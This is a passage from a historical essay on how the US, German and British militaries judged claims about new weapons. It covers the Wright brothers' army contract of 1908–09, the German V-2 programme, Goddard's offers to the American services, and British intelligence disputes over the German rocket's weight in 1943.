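- **18 January.** In their letter to Robert Nevin, their congressman, the Wrights wrote that the two longest of their 105 flights had each lasted five minutes and covered about three miles. They offered machines "of agreed specification, at a contract price", or all their technical knowledge with a licence to use their patents.
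- **21 January.** Nevin forwarded the letter to William Taft, the war secretary. He wrote that he had doubted flying machines until people who had seen the experiments convinced him, and asked that an officer grant the brothers "the privilege of demonstrating" their machine.
- **24 January.** The board's president replied that it did not fund experimental development, and that an inventor had to bring a device to practical operation at no expense to the United States.
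- **9 October.** The brothers offered Taft a machine that the army would accept only after trial flights. The price would depend on its performance, and it would have to fly at least 25 miles at 30 miles an hour or more.
- **16 October.** The board repeated its paragraph about development money, and asked for a price, a delivery date and drawings.
- **19 October.** The brothers answered that they had "no thought of asking financial assistance". They asked what performance the board wanted and offered proof of their ability whenever it wished.
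- **24 October.** The board decided that it "does not care to formulate any requirements" until actual operation had shown that a machine could fly horizontally and carry an operator.

The Wrights' machines had been flying since December 1903. The board's mistake was to demand proof by actual operation without sending anyone to look, although Nevin had asked it to send someone. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that Nevin's staff sent the January letter without a covering note, but the note of 21 January survives and the board's reply refers to it.

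The brothers' claim was also unusually easy to check, because they had named the field and the dates of their best flights. Late in 1905 a member of the French Aero-Club cabled his brother-in-law, an Ohio manufacturer named Weaver, and asked him to verify it. Weaver went to Dayton, questioned several farmers and friends of the brothers, and cabled back "Claims fully verified". From that summer until early October, an army officer could have watched the flights from the tram line or the two roads that ran past the field.

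A single visit might have misled him, however. When the Wrights invited reporters to watch in May 1904, their machine flew about 60 feet with one cylinder out of action, and the reporters never came back. The brothers also presented their case badly in October, when their letter to Taft did not mention that Wilbur had flown 24 miles in 38 minutes four days earlier. Even so, the January refusal was a false rejection, because the evidence that would have changed the decision could have been obtained for almost nothing.

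### Showing the machine without giving it away

By November 1905 the Wrights had stopped flying to protect their design, and they did not fly again until May 1908. Like Grindell Matthews, they had reason to fear that a buyer who had seen the invention would no longer need to pay for it. In a letter of 4 December, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute* (1905), Wilbur told an engineer who advised the brothers that he thought price a smaller obstacle than "overcoming incredulity" without showing so much that the machine looked easy to copy. He did not want to negotiate "after the goods have been partly delivered". When the British military attaché asked to see a flight, the brothers told him that they had taken the machine apart and invited him to investigate their past flights instead.

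In January 1905 the Wrights asked the British government for £500 for every mile covered in a trial, with nothing paid beforehand. A 50-mile flight would cost £25,000, or about $125,000. The War Office still refused to commit itself until an officer had seen a flight. A failed trial would have cost it nothing, but a ministry that signs a conditional contract must set the money aside, and its officials risk looking foolish if the newspapers hear of a deal with two bicycle makers.

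In December 1905 a French consortium signed a contract with the Wrights for a million francs, about $200,000, but it withdrew in April 1906 when the brothers would not extend its exclusive rights. Talks in Britain, France and Germany in 1907 also failed, largely because the brothers refused to fly before a buyer had signed.

The Wrights were right to fear copying. Rivals learned quickly from their public flights in 1908, and the brothers spent years suing one of them. Their secrecy is harder to defend after May 1906, when they received a US patent so broad that hardly anyone could build a successful aeroplane without infringing it. They did not fly for another two years, while French inventors began to. Their asking price for a machine, with rights that varied between offers, fell from $200,000 in 1905 to $100,000 in early 1907 and $25,000 that December.

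Weaver had partly solved the problem by showing that witnesses could confirm the machine flew without revealing how it worked. In 1906 the Aero Club of America published a list of people who had seen the flights. The next year some of the club's members approached President Roosevelt, who ordered Taft to investigate.

### Specification No. 486

The board wrote to the Wrights again in May 1907, and the brothers asked for $100,000. General James Allen, the Chief Signal Officer, advised against the machine and recommended a helicopter. He later argued that an airman in a fast aeroplane could not drop a projectile within half a mile of its target. Lieutenant Frank Lahm, who had met the Wrights in France, urged the army to reconsider.

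On 5 December Wilbur told the board that the $100,000 had included the price of "certain secrets", and that a machine alone would cost $25,000. Pricing the machine separately removed much of the disclosure problem, because the army no longer had to put a value on knowledge it had not seen. The eventual purchase gave the government no right to build copies, according to UPI (1909).

On 23 December Allen issued *Signal Corps Specification No. 486*, which invited bids for a flying machine. Its main terms were:

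- The machine had to carry two people weighing about 350 pounds together, and enough fuel for 125 miles.
- It had to stay in the air for one hour under full control and land undamaged where it had started.
- It should reach 40 miles an hour in still air, averaged over flights with and against the wind.
- Each mile an hour above or below 40 would change the price by a tenth, up to a limit of 44. The army would reject a machine that flew slower than 36.
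- The seller had three attempts at each test, all within 30 days of delivery, and bore the cost.
- The army would pay nothing until it had accepted the machine.

The Wrights could now sign a contract before showing the machine, and the army did not have to pay until it had seen the machine perform. Edwards explains that the law did not allow the army to pay a bonus, so the army asked bidders to quote a separate price for each speed.

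Newspapers mocked the army for demanding the impossible. The New York Globe objected that nobody had built anything approaching such a machine. The army nevertheless received 41 bids, ranging from $850 to $1 million, and threw out 19 of them as preposterous. It also required each bidder to enclose a cheque for a tenth of the price, which eliminated all but three of the remaining 22.

The deposit did not keep out every hopeless bid. Because it was a tenth of the price, the lowest bidder risked the least. J. F. Scott of Chicago bid $1,000, put down $100, could raise no more money, and withdrew. Augustus Herring bid $20,000 and tried to hire the Wrights to build his machine. When they refused, he delivered an engine and the middle section of a biplane, and after several extensions he lost his $2,000. The army had been willing to sign with all three bidders, at a total of $46,000, because it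 would pay only for machines that passed. On Langley's terms, it would have had to pay all three.

### The crash and the bonus

Orville Wright delivered the machine to Fort Myer, near Washington, on 20 August 1908, while Wilbur was flying in France. Within three weeks he had flown alone for more than an hour. On 17 September he took Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge, an officer who had already designed an aeroplane, as a passenger. A propeller cracked and caught a wire to the rudder, and the machine fell from about 125 feet. The crash killed Selfridge and put Orville in hospital for seven weeks.

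The brothers could no longer finish the tests within the 30 days, and Edwards finds no legal excuse for the failure. The army could have cancelled the contract, but it extended the deadline to June 1909 and then twice more. This was sensible, since it had paid nothing and thousands of people had watched the machine fly. Wilbur also made 120 flights in France between August and early January, but a sub-committee still advised the British army in January to stop work on aeroplanes.

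On 27 July 1909 Orville flew for 1 hour 12 minutes with Lahm as passenger. That left the speed test, a five-mile course to a hill at Alexandria, Virginia, and back. Bradsher (2019), in *The United States Army Buys Its First Aeroplane, 1909*, gives the speeds that the officers measured on 30 July:

- Outward: 37.735 miles an hour
- Return: 47.431 miles an hour
- Average: (37.735 + 47.431) ÷ 2 = 42.583, which the army rounded down to 42
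- Bonus: 2 miles an hour above 40 × $2,500 = $5,000
- Total price: $25,000 + $5,000 = $30,000

Averaging the two speeds correctly gives the machine's speed in still air, because a steady wind along the course slows it in one direction by as much as it speeds it up in the other. Dividing the total distance by the total time would have given only 42.03 miles per hour, because the machine spent longer on the slow leg. Either figure would have earned the same bonus, though 42.03 was barely above the 42 miles per hour required for it.

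The turn at Alexandria mattered much more, because the brothers would have received no bonus if the officers had included it in their timing. The officers left it out, as the specification implied by requiring a flying start at each end. UPI reported that the whole flight took 14 minutes 42 seconds, which works out at 40.8 miles an hour.

The contract allowed two more attempts. Orville believed the machine could reach 45 miles an hour in better conditions. A speed of 44 would have earned the brothers another $5,000, but they declined to try again. The army accepted the aeroplane on 2 August, and that autumn Wilbur taught two officers to fly it.

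### When such a contract works

Air Combat Command's *The contract that started it all* presents the Wrights' agreement as the first successful performance-based contract in the US military. Edwards argues that it proves very little about such contracts, because the army wrote the specification around a machine that already existed, the bonus had no influence on the design, and the competition was a formality. He is right that the contract did not produce the invention, but it did make the brothers carry a passenger and teach someone else to fly, neither of which they had done before signing it. More usefully, it let a sceptical army and the secretive brothers reach an agreement.

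Under a contract that pays only for performance, the seller must be able to carry the risk. If a project costs K and has a chance q of passing the test, the seller needs a price of at least K ÷ q to cover the cost on average. Langley spent about $70,000, including private money. If he had one chance in ten of success in 1898, he would have needed a price of at least $700,000 and a lender willing to risk $70,000 that would probably be lost. At $700,000, the army would still have paid $70,000 on average, so the contract would have moved the risk to Langley and his lender without making the work cheaper. The Wrights could accept $25,000 because they had already paid for most of their development and were nearly certain that the machine would fly.

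Both sides must also be able to measure the result. Speed and time in the air are easy to measure, yet even there $5,000 depended on how the officers timed a turn. Vaguer goals give a seller far more room to choose how success is measured. Edwards describes an Energy Department report that credited an incentive payment with making a test reactor in Idaho more efficient. Three years later, auditors found that the laboratory had measured efficiency against a different baseline from the one in its contract.

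The trials at Fort Myer showed that the army had bought a good aeroplane, but they did not test whether aeroplanes were useful in war, which was General Allen's original doubt. Congress gave the army no money for flying until March 1911. One congressman reportedly asked why the army was making such a fuss about aeroplanes, saying "I thought we already had one". Lieutenant Foulois, who kept the machine going in Texas, had an allowance of $150 and paid the other costs himself.

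Finally, the test itself should not be very dangerous. Payment on results gives the seller a reason to take risks, and a fixed deadline strengthens it. A storm wrecked Zeppelin's LZ 4 during a 24-hour trial for the German government. At Fort Myer on 28 July 1909, the Wrights refused to fly in a cross-wind, although their deadline was expiring and President Taft and 15,000 other people were waiting. The army gave them three more days. The engine test that the Air Ministry offered Grindell Matthews in 1924 was easier in all these respects, because the result would have been obvious, Matthews said he had already built the ray, and a failure would have hurt nobody.

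Few sellers can work unpaid until the official trial of a weapon that is ten years away. A state that wants such a weapon has to pay as the work proceeds, and it needs smaller tests before the trial to decide when to stop paying.

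## The state's own experiments: rockets in Germany and the United States, 1917 to 1945

The German army began paying for a long-range rocket about fourteen years before it could fire one at an enemy, and it ran most of the smaller tests itself. Rockets were already an old weapon. The English inventor William Congreve won official backing for his after trials around 1805, and the British fired them at Boulogne in 1806, a year after Fulton's torpedoes had failed there, and at Copenhagen in 1807. *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of Britain's official war history, describes Congreve's rockets as a great advance on earlier ones. It says William Hale later designed a rocket that spun in flight, but the rifled breech-loading gun outmatched it. A few years before the First World War, German arms makers tested a Swedish rocket with a range of about 4,000 yards. It was about a third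 as accurate as a light howitzer, and they chose mortars instead.

Liquid fuel made it possible, in theory, for a rocket to outrange any gun. A powder rocket burns its fuel in the casing that stores it, so the whole casing must withstand the pressure. A liquid-fuelled rocket keeps alcohol or petrol in one tank and liquid oxygen in another, and burns them in a small, strong chamber, so the tanks can be thin and light. The liquids also hold more energy for their weight than powder, and the engine can be shut off at a chosen speed, which sets the range.

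### Looking for someone who had measured anything

Lieutenant Colonel Karl Becker, who ran the ballistics and munitions section of the German army's ordnance office, took up rockets in 1929. He had worked on the Paris Gun, which fired about 320 shells into Paris from 80 miles away in 1918, to little effect. According to Neufeld's *Hitler, the V-2, and the Battle for Priority, 1939-1943*, Becker wanted powder rockets to carry poison gas on the battlefield and liquid-fuelled rockets to reach farther than any gun.

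Becker ordered a survey of existing work, and Walter Dornberger, an artillery captain with an engineering degree, helped carry it out. Dornberger reported that they found more fiction than fact and no exact data. He later wrote that the army wanted to be rid of "theory, unproved claims, and boastful fantasy". *Engineering Consent* (Petersen 2005) quotes one such claim from a 1927 pamphlet by Rudolf Nebel, a former fighter pilot who later led a group of Berlin amateurs. Nebel promised a rocket that would fly from Berlin to New York in thirty minutes, when rockets could barely stay in the air for more than a few seconds. When the physicist Hermann Oberth failed to finish a rocket for a film premiere, Nebel suggested lowering one from a balcony and showing the film upside down.

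In 1930 Becker made his first payment for liquid-fuel work, reported as 5,000 marks (about £250), to the amateurs. Nebel talked openly about the secret grant, and Becker broke off contact.

The German army's interest in rockets probably owed more to its shortage of heavy guns and the background of its senior officers than to the gap in the Treaty of Versailles that popular histories often cite. The two generals who commanded the army from the mid-1930s, Fritsch and Brauchitsch, were both artillerymen and saw the rocket as a gun with a longer range. The treaty limited German artillery but did not mention rockets. This omission helped, but it cannot have been the main reason, because the treaty did forbid the poison gas that Becker wanted to put in the rockets, and the army was already breaking the treaty by training men in the Soviet Union.

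The argument that a rival might get the weapon first also appeared early. At a meeting in December 1930, Colonel Karlewski of the ordnance office, with no particular country in mind, warned that if Germany was slow, "someone else may one day surprise us with the new weapon".

### The demonstration of June 1932

In 1932 Nebel reported progress, and Becker invited his group to show a rocket at Kummersdorf, an army range south of Berlin. Nebel arrived at four in the morning on 22 June with two colleagues, Klaus Riedel and Wernher von Braun, a twenty-year-old student. The rocket climbed less than half a mile, tipped over and crashed about a mile away. Breit (2025), in *Endlich verortet*, adds that its parachute never came out.

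The officers wrote that Nebel made claims against his better judgement, and they ruled out working closely with him. But they noted that his engine had "worked well for a duration of many seconds".

The German army was right to judge the rocket, the field and the people separately. The crash showed that Nebel did not have a weapon, but it was much weaker evidence against liquid-fuelled rockets in general, because the amateurs had put nearly all their effort into the engine and left steering for later. If such a poor group would have crashed its rocket nine times in ten when a good long-range rocket was possible, and 99 times in 100 when it was not, the crash would lower the odds on the whole idea by only about 9%. The group had also got the engine to run, which was the part engineers doubted most.

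Dornberger had noticed von Braun on visits to the amateurs' site, and thought the young man understood the problems far better than most of the leading men there. The army offered von Braun the chance to study for a doctorate at the University of Berlin, with his research at Kummersdorf and a stipend of 300 marks a month, provided that he kept the work secret. Nebel could not have accepted that condition, because he needed publicity to raise money. Von Braun started on 3 November 1932, and the army classified his finished thesis under the title "On Combustion Experiments".

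By the end of 1934 the army had hired the best amateurs, closed down nearly all of their groups, and denounced Nebel to the secret police. These secrecy measures stopped a good deal of nonsense, but they also left hardly anyone outside the programme who knew enough to criticise it.

### What an engine on a bench can show

Two days after Nebel's rocket crashed, Becker signed a drawing for a test stand. By December 1932 Kummersdorf had one, a concrete room with a sliding roof and a separate space where the crew could watch an engine and read its thrust, pressure, temperature and fuel consumption. The amateurs had rarely recorded any of these measurements, so they learned little from a failed launch.

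An engine that never leaves the ground can show how far a rocket will fly. Take the figures for the rocket that the army eventually built, which weighed nearly 13 tons when full, of which about 9 were alcohol and oxygen:

- Speed of the exhaust: thrust of 245,000 newtons ÷ about 125 kg of fuel and oxygen burned each second = about 1,960 metres per second.
- Full weight compared with empty weight: 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25.
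- Final speed without gravity or air: 1,960 × the natural logarithm of 3.25 (1.18) = about 2,310 metres per second.
- Final speed after losing roughly 800 metres per second to gravity and air resistance: about 1,500.
- Range: 1,500² ÷ 9.8 = about 230 km.

The first fully successful flight covered about 190 km. An officer could therefore check a claim like Nebel's before anyone built the rocket, using two test-bench measurements and an estimate of the weights. The calculation cannot show whether the rocket will fly straight, a problem that took the Germans far longer to solve.

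The army also used bench tests to decide whom to fund. In 1933 two unemployed engineers, Arthur Rudolph and Alfons Pietsch, won a small contract to build an engine. Pietsch squandered the money and disappeared. Dornberger gave Rudolph another 300 marks and sent his deputy to check on the work every week, whereas Langley had received his $50,000 without such checks. Rudolph's engine ran well in front of the officers, and Dornberger hired him.

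### From eight men to Peenemünde

The rockets, which the army numbered in a series from A-1, grew in steps:

| Rocket | Date | Thrust | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-1 | to early 1934 | 300 kg | exploded on the test stand |
| A-2 | December 1934 | 300 kg | two flew to nearly a mile and a half |
| A-3 | late 1937 | 1,500 kg | left the ground, but could not hold a course |
| A-5 | 1938 to 1942 | 1,500 kg | small-scale model for testing guidance |
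| A-4 | June to October 1942 | 25,000 kg | two failures, then a flight of 190 km |

In 1932 Dornberger had three technicians and five mechanics working on liquid fuel. By 1936 he had more than a hundred staff at Kummersdorf. That March Fritsch watched an engine test and was impressed, and Dornberger set the requirements for the A-4: a one-ton warhead and a range of 270 km, which meant twice the range and a hundred times the payload of the Paris Gun. The air force agreed to share the cost of a new research station at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast, which opened in May 1937 and later employed thousands.

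Working in steps saves money because a state can stop after a failure. Suppose a weapon requires four steps, each with an even chance of success, costing 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 units. A state that commits to all four at the start spends 1,111, while one that pays for each step only after the previous one succeeds spends an average of 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 and has the same 1 in 16 chance of getting the weapon. Working in steps takes longer, which is the argument for running them at the same time in an emergency.

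The army abandoned this approach in November 1938, when Brauchitsch ordered a factory at Peenemünde for the A-4, almost four years before one flew successfully. Neufeld puts the cost in the hundreds of millions of marks. When war began, Dornberger won the project a higher priority by promising the weapon for September 1941 instead of 1943. In November 1939 Hitler cut the project's steel from 6,000 tons a month to 2,000, and he later asked why anyone was building a factory for an untested weapon.

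In his memoirs, Dornberger blamed Hitler's doubts for the rocket's late arrival. Neufeld found that quarrels over priority delayed development by a few months at most, and that an earlier factory would have produced a defective weapon. Trials over land in the winter of 1943–44 showed that the A-4 tended to break up during its descent. Production began in January 1944 but soon had to stop while engineers looked for the fault.

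### Whether the V-2 was a false acceptance

German troops first fired the A-4 at Paris and London on 8 September 1944, and the propaganda ministry later named it the V-2. Germany launched about 3,000, mostly at London and Antwerp, according to *The Myth of the German “Wonder Weapons”* (Neufeld, 2020). The programme cost about two billion marks, or roughly 670,000 marks for each rocket fired.

The V-2 attacks killed a little over 5,000 people, and building the rockets killed at least twice as many. After British bombers hit Peenemünde in August 1943, Germany moved production into tunnels near Nordhausen, where concentration-camp prisoners blasted rock day and night and slept underground in the dust. About 3,000 had died there by the end of the first winter. Neufeld (2020), in *"Wonder Weapons" and Slave Labor*, attributes at least 10,000 of the 20,000 to 25,000 prisoner deaths at this camp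 complex to the V-2, and thinks as many as 10,000 more may have died elsewhere in the programme. Dornberger and the factory's managers had accepted camp prisoners for production before the move underground, so the SS did not force this labour on the engineers.

The V-2 was an engineering success but a military failure. Neufeld told HistoryNet that three thousand rockets with one-ton warheads carried about as much as 500 American B-17 bombers could in one trip. Britain had sent 597 aircraft against Peenemünde in a single night. The V-2 also missed by around ten miles, while Dornberger had assumed less than a kilometre. An error about sixteen times as large makes a small target, such as a railway yard, roughly 250 times harder to hit. Neufeld calls the V-2 the war's "most conspicuous waste of advanced scientific and engineering resources". The physicist Freeman Dyson, who had worked for the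 British bomber force, wrote in The New York Review of Books that its makers had in effect disarmed the German air force.

The army's best reply was that nobody could shoot the rocket down, and that it spared airmen when the air force was losing many of them over Britain. This argument has some merit, but a bomber can be used again. If it carries two tons and has a one in ten chance of being lost on each trip, it delivers nearly 20 tons on average before it is lost, so it could cost many times as much as a rocket and still be better value. Germany's flying bomb, the V-1, was a closer competitor because it carried a similar warhead for a tenth of the price or less, though British guns and fighters could stop it.

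Officials could have seen the rocket's limits in 1942. That spring Dornberger proposed firing 5,000 rockets a year at England. In May the British dropped nearly 1,500 tons of bombs on Cologne in one night, so a year of rockets would have delivered only the tonnage of three or four such raids, and much less accurately. In March the air force had asked for a theoretical study of the missile's worth, and Hitler refused. The air force was the army's rival and hardly neutral, but the study would have cost almost nothing.

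The early experiments were therefore a good bet, but the mass production was a false acceptance. Later missiles do not justify the whole programme, because they mattered for carrying nuclear warheads, and the Germans never connected rockets with nuclear weapons.

The army's method also depended on a judge who was not making the claims, and testing could not make up for the lack of one. In 1932 Becker and Dornberger were judging other people's claims. By 1939 Dornberger was promoting a rocket of his own, with promised dates that he could not meet, and his superiors depended on his judgement. In May 1943 a commission of senior officials came to Peenemünde to compare the V-1 with the V-2, and recommended both.

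Dornberger argued throughout that rival states were developing rockets too. In December 1939 he told his superiors that France, Britain, the United States and Russia were all working intensively on long-range rockets. In August 1940 he pointed out that news of the American rocket pioneer Robert Goddard had dried up since 1938 and, with no intelligence to support the idea, took this as a sign that the US War Department had stepped in.

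### Robert Goddard and the American services

Three months before Dornberger wrote that, Goddard had been offering his work to the American armed services, which showed hardly any interest. He was a physicist at Clark University in Massachusetts and had begun by taking measurements, as the Germans later would. Powder rockets turned only about 2% of their fuel's energy into motion. He raised this to as much as 63% by using a nozzle that narrowed and then widened, according to the profile *Robert Goddard*. In 1917 the Smithsonian Institution, which Langley had once run, gave him $5,000, a tenth of what the army had given Langley.

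When the United States entered the First World War, Goddard proposed military rockets to the army and the navy, but only the army responded. With money from the Signal Corps, he built a light rocket that a soldier could fire from a tube. According to NASA Earth Observatory, he and his assistant Clarence Hickman demonstrated it at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland in early November 1918, using a music stand as the launcher. Astronautix reports that the officers were very impressed and thought it would "revolutionise warfare", while Goddard admitted that another of his designs, which fired a series of cartridges, needed more work. The war ended within days, and the army dropped the project.

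Goddard flew the first liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926. The aviator Charles Lindbergh then began to support his work, and from 1930 the Guggenheim family paid for a workshop and launch site at Roswell, New Mexico. Goddard added gyroscopes and movable vanes in the exhaust to steer his rockets, much as the Germans did. But he worked with a small crew and shared little of his work, and none of his rockets reached a height of two miles.

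On 28 May 1940 Harry Guggenheim brought Goddard together with officers from army ordnance, the Army Air Corps and the navy's aeronautics bureau. Goddard offered the officers all his data, patents and facilities. They showed some interest in rockets to help aircraft take off, but little else came of the meeting. Goddard later worked on take-off rockets for the navy.

The infantry rocket of 1918 is the better candidate for a false rejection, because the army had seen it work. But peace had removed most of its value, and it still lacked the shaped charge that later made it formidable, a hollowed explosive that drives a jet of metal through armour. *A Brief History of Rocketry* (White Sands Missile Range Museum, 2020) recounts how Hickman and two army officers, Leslie Skinner and Edward Uhl, combined the rocket and the shaped charge in the Second World War to make the bazooka. Ending a wartime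 contract in 1918 was reasonable, but leaving the idea almost untouched for two decades was less so, since one officer and a small workshop could have kept it going.

The delay did limited harm. The United States had no rocket in service when Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and by the end of the war its army was buying them at a rate of $150 million a year, according to govinfo's *U.S. Rocket Ordnance, Development and Use in World War II*. The country could move quickly partly because Hickman was still available. The government had put him in charge of a new rocket research group in July 1940.

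Turning down a long-range rocket in 1940 was the right decision. The United States had the industry to build bombers in huge numbers, and Germany's experience shows that an American V-2 would have been worth little without a nuclear warhead, which did not yet exist. The officers were less justified in making so little of the data Goddard was offering them. His rockets had climbed scarcely higher than the German A-2s of 1934, so anyone who judged him by altitude would have taken his work for a hobby. But two army engineers could have spent a month at Roswell measuring his thrust and fuel flow, and worked out what a larger engine would do.

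## Secret reports about a rival's weapon: Britain and the German rocket, 1943 to 1944

The British government's advisers had to judge Dornberger's rocket from scraps of secret information, because they could not question its inventor or test it. For more than a year they disagreed about whether the rocket existed and whether it weighed ten tons or a hundred.

### What reached London by June 1943

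In November 1939 an anonymous writer offered the British naval attaché in Oslo details of German weapons if the BBC would alter the opening of its German-language news broadcast. The BBC did so, and he sent a report that mentioned large rockets and an experimental station at Peenemünde. It covered so many subjects that some officials took it for a German hoax. Much of it proved accurate, but the intelligence services had more urgent problems and learned almost nothing more about the rockets for three years.

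Late in 1942 an untested agent sent London the first of three reports of rocket trials near Swinemünde, on the Baltic. Early in 1943 other informants linked the trials to Peenemünde, according to *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*. That March, hidden microphones in a camp for captured generals recorded Wilhelm von Thoma telling another prisoner that he had seen huge rockets at a German testing ground. He added that the programme must be late, because he had heard no large explosions from London. Thoma did not know that anyone was listening, so he had no reason to mislead the British.

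Prisoners under interrogation were less reliable. Hunt's *Lost In Space* recounts that one prisoner, who had been right about other weapons, described a 120-ton rocket with a warhead of 60 to 80 tons and a range of 1,800 km. According to another report, the Germans were testing the rocket in South America.

Aerial photographs from the spring of 1942 showed heavy building work at Peenemünde. In April 1943, interpreters went back over these and three later sets and found no clear sign of a rocket. In June, new photographs showed objects that looked about 38 feet long and 7 feet across.

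The War Office warned the Chiefs of Staff about the German rocket on 11 April 1943, and they recommended that Duncan Sandys, a junior minister at the Ministry of Supply and Churchill's son-in-law, lead an investigation. R. V. Jones, the physicist in charge of scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry, thought the army was "barking too soon". He explained in a lecture, reprinted as the CIA's *Scientific Intelligence* (1947), that he believed nobody yet knew enough to take countermeasures. Sandys thought it more urgent to establish that the rocket existed and prepare against it than to learn its exact design.

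On 26 June Jones set out his conclusions in an interim report. German History in Documents and Images' *Miracle Weapons* (1943) reprints his summary:

- Agents, prisoners and photographs showed, beyond any suspicion of "planting", that the Germans were developing a long-range rocket at Peenemünde.
- It was about 38 feet long and 6 to 7 feet across, and weighed 40 to 80 tons.
- The Germans had trouble controlling it in flight and might not have solved the problem.
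- The engineers would probably prefer to wait until 1944 at least, but Hitler reportedly wanted it within months. If he got his way it would be erratic, and London would be the only target worth attacking.
- Production was probably small.
- The only immediate countermeasure was to bomb Peenemünde.

Jones was right about everything important except the weight, which was several times too high.

### Lord Cherwell's argument

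Ministers met on 29 June to decide what to do. Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, the former Frederick Lindemann who had quarrelled with Tizard over air defence in the 1930s, told them that the rocket story was a cover plan. Betts (2014), in *Nuclear Belief Systems and Individual Policy-Makers*, quotes the minutes from Sandys's papers. The case that Cherwell and other sceptics made ran roughly as follows, with their usual assumption about fuel written in:

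1. The reported weapon had to fly more than 100 miles, and the objects in the photographs were 38 feet long and 7 feet across.
2. It would burn cordite, the solid propellant in every British service rocket.
3. A single-stage rocket could not fly more than 40 miles, so this one would need several stages, and a rocket of that size would weigh 60 tons or more.
4. Anything so heavy would need a large projector to launch it, probably near a railway, and reconnaissance aircraft would be likely to spot it.
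5. The Germans would have had to build it without an intermediate step, although Britain "could certainly not develop" such a thing in under five years.
6. They were therefore probably not building it. The objects lying uncamouflaged at Peenemünde were there to hide something else, possibly a flying bomb.

If the fuel was cordite, most of this was sound. A cordite rocket, like any powder rocket, needs a thick and heavy casing. The formula that predicts the German rocket's range from its exhaust speed shows how much this matters. Take a cordite rocket with the same exhaust speed, 1,960 metres per second, but so heavy a casing that it weighs only 1.75 times as much full as empty:

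- Final speed without gravity or air: 1,960 × the natural logarithm of 1.75 (0.56) = about 1,100 metres per second.
- Final speed after losing roughly 300 to gravity and air: about 800.
- Range: 800² ÷ 9.8 = about 65 km, or 40 miles.

With its thin tanks, the German rocket weighed 3.25 times as much full as empty. The same rough formula gives it a range of about 140 miles with one stage. The finished weapon had a longer normal maximum range, 200 to 220 miles, according to *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*. The Germans also built a long-range solid-fuel rocket, the Rheinbote, but it needed four stages to carry a warhead of about 40 kg.

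A liquid-fuelled rocket did not need several stages. It did not need a projector either, because the Germans steered it with vanes in its exhaust from the moment it left the ground. Hunt writes that Cherwell doubted even a liquid-fuelled single-stage rocket could fly 150 miles. If Hunt is right, Cherwell was still assuming much less fuel than thin tanks could carry.

The Germans had also taken the intermediate steps that Cherwell thought were missing. They had fired smaller liquid-fuelled rockets from 1934 onwards, where British agents could not see them.

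Cherwell had shown that a 60-ton cordite rocket made little sense as a weapon. This meant that either there was no rocket or the experts had the fuel and the weight wrong. He concluded that there was no rocket, although agents, prisoners and photographs all pointed to one, and the fuel and the weight were largely British guesses.

Sandys argued against the idea of a hoax, telling the meeting that the Germans would hardly invite heavy bombing of a valuable research station by leaving dummy rockets there. Jones had evidence of Peenemünde's value that no hoaxer could have planned. A clerk in the German Air Ministry had sent the experimental stations new instructions for claiming petrol coupons, and the address list placed Peenemünde above several important stations.

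Cherwell was right on two points. The Germans had no 60-ton rocket, and they were testing a flying bomb at Peenemünde.

### The people who knew about liquid fuel

In April 1943 the War Office had asked two scientists whether such a rocket was feasible: Professor Charles Ellis, the army's scientific adviser, and Sir Alwyn Crow, who ran rocket development at the Ministry of Supply and had spent eight years working on cordite, a solid fuel. According to Crow's *The Rocket as a Weapon of War in the British Forces*, his department chose solid fuel in the 1930s because it was simpler and cheaper. The department considered designs with ranges of 500 and 900 miles, roughly the distances from London to Berlin and to Rome, but dropped them before the war to concentrate on anti-aircraft rockets. Sandys had commanded an anti-aircraft regiment that tried out such rockets, so his experience was also with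 cordite.

Britain did have a liquid-fuelled rocket, designed to help aircraft take off. By 1942 Isaac Lubbock and Geoffrey Gollin, engineers from Shell, were testing the rocket, nicknamed "Lizzy", at a Ministry of Supply station near Horsham, according to Wilcock (1992), in *Obituary*. The ministry that employed both Crow and Sandys therefore already had people working on liquid fuel, which the Germans were using.

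It is not entirely clear why nobody brought in Lubbock and Gollin sooner. Officials probably treated the German weapon as a question for the rocket department and Lizzy as a question about aircraft. Harlow notes in *Westcott A Chronology* that Crow's postwar lecture on British rockets leaves out Lubbock and Gollin's work. Much as with de Mole's tank, one office did not consult another that had the answer.

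An earlier consultation might not have settled the matter at once, because British designers expected to force the liquids into the engine with compressed air, which needs heavy bottles. On a visit to the United States in the late summer of 1943, Lubbock learned of a rocket that used a pump instead. Within days of his return he sketched a liquid-fuelled rocket of the size in the photographs. Ellis said Lubbock's information "completely altered the picture". All eleven members of a scientific committee except Crow then agreed that a single-stage rocket could carry a ton or more for 200 miles.

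Jones concluded from such cases that an expert on British weapons is one more source, who "spies on the laws of nature" and can be wrong like any other spy, so intelligence officers should question the expert's evidence when it conflicts with the rest. Jones had learned this in 1940, when an authority on radio waves said that the Germans could not be guiding bombers to England by short-wave beams, and a search aircraft then found the beams.

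### Estimates many times too high

The people who believed in the rocket made the opposite mistake. The table compares their estimates with the real weapon, using figures from *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, Jones's interim report and *The Long-Range Rocket*, a later chapter of the official history.

| Date | Source of estimate | Total weight (tons) | Warhead (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 April 1943 | War Office paper | 9.5 | 1.25 |
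| mid-May 1943 | Sandys | 70 | up to 10 |
| 26 June 1943 | Jones | 40 to 80 | no figure |
| 28 June 1943 | Sandys | 60 to 100 | 2 to 8 (explosive only) |
| October 1943 | scientists' committee, for a range of 130 miles | no figure | up to 15 |
| November 1943 | Sir Stafford Cripps, a minister, after meeting the scientists | 60 to 70 | 10 |
| 16 July 1944 | Jones | no figure | 3 to 7 |
| 10 August 1944 | Jones | about 12 | about 1 |
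| | The real rocket | nearly 13 | just under 1 |

The first estimate was close by luck, since it apparently assumed solid fuel and described a rocket 95 feet long, twice the true length. The later ones went wrong largely because the experts knew an object's size but had to guess what filled it. A solid cylinder of cordite 38 feet long and 7 feet across has a volume of about 1,460 cubic feet and, at about 100 pounds per cubic foot, weighs some 65 tons. The real rocket was narrower, and only part of it held fuel. Its two tanks held about 150 cubic feet each, according to *The German V2 Rocket Bomb* (2019), and together carried about nine tons of liquid.

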